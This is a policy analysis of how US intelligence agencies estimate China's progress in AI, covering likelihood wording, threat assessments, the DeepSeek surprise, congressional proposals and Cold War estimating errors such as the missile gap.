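|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1 to 5 per cent |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5 to 20 per cent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20 to 45 per cent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45 to 55 per cent |
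| Likely | Probable | 55 to 80 per cent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80 to 95 per cent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95 to 99 per cent |

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, while likelihood describes how probable the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that the next toss has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Northland's analysts would write that Southland has probably trained a frontier model, and then, in a new sentence, that they have low confidence in this because it depends on one message.

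Confidence levels have no percentages attached. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found that the original 2007 directive never defined the levels, so agencies used them differently. The current version lists factors that may affect confidence, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still doesn't define "high" or "low".

The likelihood scale also helps readers interpret claims by other officials. Michael Kratsios, who wrote that Moonshot had "likely" trained AI models on its servers in Thailand, works for the White House and did not have to follow the directive. An intelligence analyst who used the same word would have been allowing a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Moonshot used the servers for something else.

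Uncertainty also builds up when one claim depends on another. Suppose a company likely had certain servers and, if it did, likely trained its new model on them. If "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, the chance that both are true is between 30 per cent (0.55 × 0.55) and 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). Two "likely" steps can therefore lead to an "unlikely" conclusion. A reader who sees the conclusion repeated without either qualification will think it much firmer than it is.

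### Agreement, dissent and publication

The main public estimate is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The National Intelligence Council, which is part of ODNI, produced it and earlier editions with the rest of the intelligence community. The Federation of American Scientists lists directives that govern the process, including one for the National Intelligence Board, where senior officials discuss major estimates, and one for the warning system. The warning directive is public only in redacted form.

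When agencies coordinate an assessment, they can settle on sentences so general that every agency can accept them. To guard against this, the directive tells analysts to point out significant disagreements between agencies. The public assessments sometimes do so. For example, ODNI (2025) attributed specifically to the CIA the view that Covid-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 passage on China's AI records a disagreement, perhaps because the agencies all agree or because the published judgements are too broad to disagree with.

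Congress requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to produce a threat assessment every year. The latest one uses information available up to 14 March 2026, four months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the public text was already out of date when policymakers in Washington began arguing about that model. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

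### China's AI in the threat assessments

Most of the material on China's AI in the two assessments is a judgement of either what China can do (capability) or what it wants to do (intention).

| Year | Capability | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A "boom in generative AI"; Chinese companies lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 |
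| 2026 | China is the "most capable competitor" and is spreading the use of AI at scale, at home and abroad | China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" |

The judgements of intention are more precise than those of capability, with a date and, in 2025, a probability of at least 95 per cent. But they also depended least on secret information, since in 2017 China's State Council published its goal of world leadership by 2030. Espionage could add more on capability, where the public text is vague, because China could be the "most capable competitor" whether it lagged by two weeks or two years.

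The passages on AI and China in the two assessments don't give a lag in months, a score gap or a forecast of when China might catch up. ODNI did give numbers on other subjects in the 2026 assessment, projecting that the missiles able to threaten the United States would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035 and estimating that al-Qaeda "probably" had between 15,000 and 28,000 members. An analyst could similarly write, for example, that China's best unreleased model was probably between three and nine months behind America's.

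ODNI may have withheld a classified estimate of the lag for fear of revealing how the agencies got it. The agencies may also disagree about the lag, or may never have estimated it. A simpler difficulty is that a lag compares two countries, while a threat assessment mostly describes one. To calculate the lag, the agencies would need to know what American companies have built but not released, and studying American companies is not their main job.

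On intention, the 2025 text has "almost certainly" and "most influential AI power", while the 2026 text states the judgement without a likelihood and has "global AI leader". Under the directive, analysts should note changes of judgement in regular publications, but the 2026 AI section doesn't explain the new wording. ODNI most likely shortened the text and meant the same thing. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, also gave no likelihood when she repeated the judgement to the House Intelligence Committee on 19 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she describes her testimony as the intelligence community's view and not her own.

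A change of government can change what the assessments cover. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in 2024 or 2025, but that the agencies had dropped almost all discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference. The Trump administration had spent the previous year dismantling government work on those subjects. The assessment's foreword also credits Trump by name with "sealing" the Mexican border. The directive forbids analysts to shape their judgements to suit a policy, and there is no public evidence that anyone changed the judgement on China's AI. But if officials can leave a subject out, the space a threat gets is a poor guide to how seriously analysts take it.

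These texts therefore give little support to either side in the argument over how large the American lead is. In 2026 ODNI referred to America's "leading position" in AI innovation, which is consistent with Trump's and Bessent's claims that the country is ahead, but nothing in the public text supports their claim that it is "substantially" ahead.

### The DeepSeek surprise

In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, and claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that the models had cost far less to develop. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, treats their surprise as evidence that the intelligence agencies had not given proper warning.

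The signs it lists were all public. From 2023, Chinese newspapers and magazines ran admiring profiles of DeepSeek that covered its pursuit of AGI and its 1,950-square-metre office in Beijing's technology district. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, had the country's largest scheme for helping developers pay for compute, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

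Most of these signs look more informative in hindsight than they would have at the time. China had dozens of AI companies, many with ambitious founders, large offices and help from a city government. An analyst who put all of them on a watch list would have included DeepSeek but would not have warned anyone about R1. SemiAnalysis' articles were more useful because they were about DeepSeek specifically. The best clue was V3, which anyone could have tested in the weeks before R1 came out.

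The Cipher Brief identifies two main failures. First, the agencies still spent most of their effort on traditional security threats and too little on foreign technology. Second, they were too distant from industry. Analysts had to go through a slow approval process before contacting people at American companies, because the agencies treated such contact as intelligence collection.

A weakness of the second criticism is that more conversations with America's leading AI developers might not have produced a warning, since many of them were also surprised, according to the same piece. Talking to specialists who followed Chinese companies closely would have been more useful, and the agencies could have read much of the specialists' work without talking to anyone.

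The Special Competitive Studies Project made the first criticism before the surprise, in its memo to the incoming Trump administration. The opinion piece repeats one of the memo's sentences almost word for word, so the two texts are better read as one argument than as separate findings.

Nobody outside the government can say how badly the agencies did. They may have missed DeepSeek, noticed it but failed to see why it mattered, or written a good warning that officials did not read. Each failure needs a different remedy, and more spies would help only with the first. The government could settle much of the question by declassifying the date of the first report on DeepSeek's models and a list of the offices that received it.

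### What Congress has proposed

Critics of the agencies have mostly asked for net assessments, which compare the strengths and weaknesses of both sides, whereas an ordinary estimate describes only the rival. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the agencies to produce net assessments of important technologies regularly, with help from private companies, and to brief Congress and the public on them every year. A net assessment of AI could include the figure that the threat assessments lack.

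The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a bill approved by a House committee in November 2025, had a section on net assessments of China and another on a senior "mission manager" to oversee intelligence work on the country. It also had a title on open-source intelligence and would have banned DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' computers. The bill called for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of assessment, on China's biotechnology, but none of its section headings mentions an estimate on AI.

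These were proposals. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* explains that the House and Senate committees negotiated the final law. Congress enacted it in December 2025 as one division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for the following year, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has more on AI. It would write Directive 203 into law, so that a future director could not simply withdraw the rules on likelihood, sources and dissent. It would create a fellowship for intelligence employees to work at technology companies, which responds to the complaint about distance from industry. It would also set up a three-year pilot programme at the NSA to share threat intelligence with companies that develop frontier AI.

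Another clause would give intelligence agencies a formal part in export policy. The Director of National Intelligence would have to send the President and Congress an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence to export AI technology, such as a particular chip that China wanted to buy. But the estimate of China's position could be badly out of date by the end of the 90 days. Kimi K3, for example, fell from third to ninth in the world in about two months.

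The two committees also disagreed about the National Intelligence Management Council. The House wanted its China mission manager to sit on the council, but in August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended repealing the law that established it. The Senate bill would also limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. If the bill passes, an organisation outside the intelligence agencies, perhaps CAISI, may have to supply the American half of any net assessment.

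A House spending bill would instead assign the assessment to the State Department. Dang reports in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* that the draft would give the department 180 days to describe China's progress in AI, name its leading companies and compare its systems with American ones. The department would have to use "independent, publicly available benchmarks" to measure progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself without human help.

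A public report with a stated method would let outsiders check the government's reasoning, which they can't do with the threat assessments. But like other public testing, it would miss unreleased models, and AI that improves itself would probably appear first inside a company. The State Department would therefore need classified evidence to answer the most important part of the question.

### Companies as sources and customers

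On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some of its top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work to help them stay ahead. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), the briefings appeared to break with a long-standing policy against giving American companies foreign trade secrets for commercial advantage.

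In its August report, the Senate Intelligence Committee directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to set up "bidirectional information exchanges" with AI developers. The government would warn companies about foreign threats and invite them to report what they had seen, including attempts to distil their models. The agencies need these reports because only Anthropic, for example, has full records of who has been using Claude.

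But Anthropic also gains if Washington believes that Chinese companies are copying Anthropic's models, because that belief strengthens the case for the tighter export controls it wants, which would hold back its competitors. An intelligence agency can hear one company's claim from several sources and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

Suppose Northland's leading AI company tells an intelligence agency that Southland is only three months behind because it copies. The agency puts the figure in an assessment and briefs a parliamentary committee, whose chairman repeats it in a speech. The company then quotes the chairman when it asks for a ban on chip sales. The company, the agency and the committee now seem to agree, but the figure came only from the company.

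Nobody has shown that this happened with China. Kratsios did not say where he got his "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. If it came from Anthropic, his statement adds the government's authority to the accusation but little new evidence. If it came from an intercepted message or an informant at Moonshot, it is a second source, which makes the case much stronger.

The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring analysts to describe a source's motives and possible bias. Readers with clearances may see those descriptions, but the public version of the threat assessment omits them. An agency could also ask for a company's raw records instead of its summary, and check those records against evidence from organisations with different interests. Nvidia, for example, gains from selling chips to China, so it has a strong incentive to point out mistakes in an argument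 for stopping the sales.

The CIA's briefings to companies make it harder for the agency to keep its distance from them. A company that learns what the agency believes about China can, even without meaning to, shape its next report to fit that view. If the briefings include Chinese companies' training methods, Beijing will also be better able to argue that Washington's complaints about distillation are a double standard.

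### How Beijing judges the gap

No Chinese government estimate of the gap is public. The public Chinese estimates come from individuals such as the academic Zhang Yaqin and the company founder Tang Jie. China Daily, a state newspaper, took its score gap from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American-owned firm, but its choice of a flattering foreign number reveals little about what Chinese leaders are told in private.

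In 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) expected China to speed up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, and described its leaders as convinced that Washington was trying to contain them. This suggests that Beijing sees its dependence as dangerous, but it does not show how far behind Beijing thinks it is, because a country that relies on a rival for chips has good reason to make its own whether it is three months or three years behind.

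Chinese analysts have different evidence from their American counterparts. The best American models are closed, so Chinese analysts can study them only from the outside, but they can read a great deal in the American press about what worries employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Axios reported in November that both companies had much stronger unreleased models, but did not say how much stronger. A cautious planner in Beijing might assume a large difference and conclude that China was falling further behind. An equally cautious planner in Washington could look at the public tests, allow for unreleased Chinese models, and conclude that China had almost caught up, so both governments could believe they were losing the race.

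## How past estimates of rival weapons programmes compared with the truth

American officials have often believed they were losing an arms race, and declassified records show how wrong they were. They overestimated the German atomic bomb project in the Second World War, the Soviet bomber force in the mid-1950s and the Soviet missile force from 1957 to 1961. They also expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to come years later than it did. These four cases are unusually well documented, but they are famous because the estimates were bad, so they are not a fair sample of intelligence work.

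### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He expected the first American bombs in 1944. James Conant, another leader of the project, wrote in a memo quoted by the Nuclear Museum that Germany might be ahead "by as much as a year", because it had started in 1939 with the same facts and still had plenty of good scientists.

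Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German programme. He assumed the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had drawn the same conclusions. He also wanted the American project to move faster, and the German threat was a good argument for that.

German scientists knew roughly what the Americans knew, but in 1942 they decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be worth attempting during the war. One of them had also wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for reactors, which left only expensive heavy water. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and German scientists had still not done so when Germany surrendered in May 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Conant had feared that Germany was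 a year ahead, but it was at least 29 months behind on that step.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because it could easily track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and that he could not treat the question as closed. Allied investigators found strong evidence in captured German papers in November 1944, but Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring. His caution was reasonable, since missing a real German bomb would have been far worse than chasing an imaginary one. But as Wellerstein notes, the uncertainty also suited him, because the threat of a German bomb could justify almost anything. By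 the end of 1944 even scientists at Los Alamos, where the project designed its bombs, seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left.

### The first Soviet bomb

In October 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 CIA analysts had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Burr (2009) found that they gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, after an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test.

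The CIA expected the Soviet Union to test its first atomic bomb about eight years after the first American test in July 1945, but it took just over four. The agency's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but he was measuring from the earliest date the agency had thought possible.

The analysts' main mistake was to think that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviet Union back however good its scientists and spies were. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Washington and London had bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of processing equipment. But the analysts did not know that the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

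American analysts had a good clue in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. That June, CIA analysts worked out that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two large reactors, but they concluded from pre-war geological surveys that it could not have enough ore to run them.

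American analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union would need about as long to build a bomb as the United States had. But Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work, and they had German experts, spies inside the American project and a published American report on it. Burr estimates that the spying saved them a year or two. The CIA believed until at least 1950 that it had not helped at all.

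### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the same ten Bison heavy bombers apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft out of service, inferred a force of up to 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

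The trick worked because American analysts already expected the Soviet Union to want a large fleet of bombers that could reach America. In a National Intelligence Estimate of March 1956, the intelligence agencies admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they relied on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They warned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did. But the agencies went on projecting 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. Garthoff gives these figures in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

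The same agencies underestimated the Soviet medium bombers, which could hit Europe and Asia but not most of America. They expected about 700 by 1958, but the Soviets had more than twice that many by 1960. American analysts thought first about attacks on America, while Soviet planners also worried about American and allied forces near their borders.

By 1958 the CIA had used U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet aircraft factories to correct the heavy-bomber estimates. The United States had meanwhile sped up production of its B-52 bomber, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

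### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then, American agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and began to predict a very large force.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares several of the estimates with later counts of real launchers. The table adds Garthoff's figure for 1957 and the final correction, which comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961). For August 1960, the table gives the forecast that the CIA's director preferred.

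| Date of estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Air Force view | Launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | – | – | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (that month) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | | 91 | |

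The June 1961 estimate of the force the Soviet Union already had was wrong by a factor of at least 12, so the agencies' errors were not limited to forecasts.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the CIA to overestimate Soviet missile production. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. But analysts could not ignore everything he said. In January 1960 he said the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, when the American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA looked again and found that he was substantially correct.

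Nobody had found an operational launch site, so the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) had to infer missile numbers from factories and motives. Its low figures assumed that one plant was making missiles, and its high figures assumed two. It described its judgement of how large a force Soviet leaders wanted as the estimate's "critical feature". Most agencies thought the leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed about to start. The Air Force thought they wanted decisive superiority, so it predicted more missiles.

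Some evidence suggested that both numbers were too high. A panel of outside missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but only 15 had taken place by August. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles could require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen any trace of them. In the spring of 1960, after the Air Force reluctantly shared its own list of suspected launch locations, a working group reviewed about 95 of them and could confirm only the known test range.

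Inlow found this baffling, while the Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the sites. Neither could prove the other wrong, because U-2 flights had not covered much of the Soviet Union, and they stopped when the Soviets shot down one of the planes in May 1960.

The Corona satellite returned its first usable photographs in August 1960. By the summer of 1961 satellites had photographed several missile complexes under construction, and many suspected areas that turned out to have none. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Evidence from the test range showed that the Soviets were developing new missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better one. American analysts had misread the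 continued tests of the old missile as preparation for deploying it widely.

The Air Force, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, and its estimates were the highest. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and their estimates were the lowest and the most accurate. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy may therefore have reached accurate estimates partly because low ones served their interests.

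### The American build-up

Once the missile gap had disappeared, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the United States was planning too many missiles because of an exaggerated estimate. He also worried that a large American force might affect a later Soviet build-up. He had little influence. In November 1961 officials set the number of American ICBMs at 1,200, according to Weapons and Warfare.

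The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then grew to 1,371 by mid-1970. The evidence for Kaysen's worry is mixed, although this growth appears to support it. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet weapons quoted in the blog post *the soviet missile threat* (2008), concluded from Soviet documents that the main causes of the growth were the inertia of the country's arms industry and the lack of any mechanism to restrain it. Garthoff makes the narrower criticism that American estimators hardly ever considered that Soviet plans might depend on American ones.

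The agencies then began to underestimate Soviet missile numbers. In 1964 they predicted 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, at most about half the real number. Even the Air Force expected no more than 900. In their 1965 estimate, the agencies explicitly assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent".

### Team B

These low estimates gave critics of the CIA good reason to complain. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, allowed a group of outside critics called Team B to write a competing assessment. His predecessor, William Colby, had refused, saying he found it hard to imagine how such a group could be more thorough than the intelligence agencies.

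Team B argued that the official estimates misunderstood what Soviet leaders wanted. Its report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), accused the agencies of ignoring the possibility that the Soviet Union believed it could "fight and win" a nuclear war. That was a fair question, but photographs of missiles could not show what Soviet leaders believed. Team B did badly on the predictions that could be checked. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes a later critic who called the group's forecasts "wildly off the mark", including one that the Soviet Union would build the Backfire bomber in large numbers. The article also quotes Garthoff's conclusion that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Garthoff had worked on CIA estimates, so he was not a neutral judge, but he could check Team B's claims against declassified records.

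The missile panel of 1959 is a better example of a useful second opinion. Its members were mostly engineers and officers who had built American missiles. They had predicted how many missile tests the Soviet Union would run, and when it ran fewer, they changed their minds about the pace of its programme. They still thought 400 to 500 missiles might be ready by late 1962, which was far too many, but they moved the official estimate in the right direction. Two panels are not much evidence, but they suggest that outside critics help more when they make predictions that could prove them wrong than when they start from a strong view of the enemy's character.

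### Errors that recur

Analysts repeatedly inferred output from capacity. In the 1940s they counted the uranium ore they knew about and assumed that the Soviet Union could not have enough for a bomb, ignoring supplies they had not found. In 1960 they counted Soviet factories and assumed that the Soviet Union would use them to build missiles, ignoring the possibility that its leaders would choose to wait.

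Analysts also took Soviet boasts as evidence of real plans, though the opposite rule would have failed too. The Soviet government showed off bombers and missiles that it barely had, but kept quiet about an atomic bomb that was almost ready.

Assuming that a rival thinks as you do led to both overestimates and underestimates. It led Compton to imagine a German crash programme, and it led later American analysts to expect a Soviet force aimed mainly at America. In early 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, but it eventually built 709. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions. They did better than the Americans on ICBMs but also did poorly on medium-range missiles.

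Estimators with budgets at stake tended to find a threat large enough to justify them. Others exaggerated out of caution. Garthoff describes a belief among intelligence officers that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. This belief ignores the cost of the extra defences and the possibility that the rival will respond to them.

### How well the comparison fits AI

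Outsiders can test a released AI model, which makes boasting much less effective. Khrushchev's claim about mass production lasted for more than two and a half years. Within about a week, British and American hacking tests challenged Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best American models. Public tests also set a minimum for China's abilities, since its best model must be at least as good as the best one that testers have downloaded. The CIA had no such minimum for Soviet missiles. An American overestimate on the scale of the missile gap would have to concern China's unreleased models or what its companies will do next.

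The capability of an unreleased AI model is harder to estimate than the number of missiles a rival has. Missiles need launchers, which analysts could count once satellites could see them. Even a sharp photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good a new model is. An informant like Penkovsky could find out if he had access to a company's internal test results.

The first Soviet bomb is the closest parallel to China's position in AI. In both cases the leader controlled a scarce input and restricted exports, while the follower could learn from the leader's work and knew that the goal was achievable. The CIA assumed the shortage would hold the Soviets back and overestimated their lag by a factor of two. Analysts who expect a shortage of chips to hold China back should therefore look for an equivalent of the Bitterfeld calcium, such as purchases of memory or cooling equipment too large for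 the number of chips they think China has. If they find it, they should question their chip count before they dismiss the purchases. They can also correct their estimates every few months, when new Chinese models come out, whereas the CIA had no Soviet weapon to check its estimate against until the bomb went off in 1949.

Estimates of AI capability need to be corrected sooner than missile estimates did, because the facts about AI change much faster. American intelligence took nearly four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to correct its estimate of the missile gap. The corrected estimate was still useful two years later because missile sites took so long to build. It predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and there were 91. The lag between states in AI is only a few months, so a correction that took four years would describe models that nobody used any more. Policies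 based on the original estimate could easily last that long, since data centres and chip restrictions, like the 1,200 American missiles, can remain after the estimate that justified them has been corrected.

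## Whether announced targets for AI leadership or parity are credible

Several states have announced their goals for AI, whereas American analysts in the 1950s had to guess how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted. China has published dated goals since July 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The US government has since declared that it wants "dominance", and smaller countries have named the rank they hope to reach.

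An announced target for AI leadership or parity is more credible if outsiders can measure it and the country is paying for it. It is also more credible if the country has met its earlier deadlines and industrial targets, and if the people the target is meant for have a reason to act on it. Outsiders can't measure most of the announced targets, because hardly any comes with a test that the country could fail.

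### The 2017 plan

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's three steps in English. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

| Year | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications" lead the world | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
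| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications lead the world; China is the "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

Only the industry targets are numbers. For the core industry they imply growth of about 21 per cent a year from 2020 to 2030.

American intelligence agencies read the last step as a plan to "displace" the United States, as Gabbard told Congress. This is a fair inference because there can be only one primary innovation centre, and in 2017 most people would have said it was in America. But the three steps don't mention the United States, and several countries could be at "world-leading levels" at once.

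The American version also leaves out what China wants to lead in. The State Council's plan listed manufacturing, medicine, cities, farming and defence among the intended uses for 2025. It came out five years before ChatGPT, and none of its three steps mentions general intelligence. If China led in using AI in factories and hospitals in 2030 but its best models were six months behind, Beijing could claim to have met much of its goal, and Washington could still truthfully say it had not been displaced.

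### Later plans and general intelligence

In August 2025 China's State Council (2025) launched the "AI Plus" initiative, whose dated targets are about using AI. The council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and China to have become a "smart society" by 2035. It did not specify whether the rate is a share of people, households or firms. The initiative also supports research on chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs, but sets no target for how capable the models should be.

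General intelligence appears briefly in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature passed in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Johanna Costigan points out that the plan only encourages people to explore "pathways" towards it, and that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine with a human-like mind. The government's work report for 2026 didn't mention general AI. Costigan concludes that Beijing sees it as a worthwhile goal for the longer term. The plan also calls for a brain-inspired general intelligence system, in a list of brain-science projects, but sets no date for either goal.

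The plan mentions AI as a whole 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also writing in the DigiChina forum.

None of the 20 headline indicators in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* measures what Chinese AI can do. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. The government labels each indicator "binding" or "anticipated". The indicators for grain production capacity (about 725 million tonnes) and forest cover are binding, but all three for innovation are only anticipated. The plan also has a parity goal of sorts, that the fields where China is level with or ahead of other countries should "clearly increase", but it doesn't list those fields or give their current number.

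None of the three documents sets a goal of having the world's most capable model. Chinese companies may still have that goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI.

### American and South Korean goals

The US government's AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase that Chorzempa quotes. This goal is even harder to measure than the Chinese goals because it has no date or numbers. Taken literally, it was already out of reach in July 2026, when a Chinese model ranked third in the world. A weaker version, that American companies should have the best models, can be checked on Epoch AI's index and was met throughout 2023 to 2025. That makes it more credible than the Chinese goal for 2030, though it is also easier, because America only has to keep a position it already has.

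Chorzempa thinks the American and Chinese AI plans are more alike than they look. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed it up, and favour open models despite the risks. They differ mainly in method. The Trump administration mostly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants the state to help build chips, computing networks and a national market for data.

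A government that promises a high rank in AI without naming the measure can later choose one on which it does well. South Korea's government, for example, has said it wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. The country already ranks first in AI patents per person, with 14.3 per 100,000 people, compared with 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. But no South Korean company has ever had the most capable model.

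### Money

Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, but the Chinese figure leaves out a lot.

Much of the missing money is public. Chinese government "guidance funds", which invest state money in favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. ciw.news concludes that the true comparison is "considerably closer", though the gap may narrow by less than that suggests. Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is less than $8 billion a year, and adding that to China's private figure lowers the ratio to 14 to 1. Even if the funds spent it all in the last ten of those years, the ratio would be about 9 to 1.

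Stanford's figure also seems to leave out large companies' internal investment. Alibaba alone plans to invest almost $18 billion a year, more than Stanford's total for all of China. Counting such spending would not obviously improve China's relative position, though, because American companies spend far more. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Chan.

A country that invests a ninth as much as its rival will find it hard to take the lead in frontier models, which need enormous amounts of compute, but it could still lead in applications. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Chan describes AI for robots and other machines as a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund.

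### The record so far

China has probably met the 2025 step of its plan, but the bar was very low. The goal was for "some" technologies and applications to lead the world. When the State Council set that goal in 2017, it wrote in the same document that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition, so by its own account China had already met that part of the goal.

China's target of "major breakthroughs in basic theories" is harder to meet, and the evidence of progress is mixed. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, and it holds 74 per cent of the world's AI patents. But more than half of all citations of AI patents are to American ones, which suggests that inventors still build mostly on American work.

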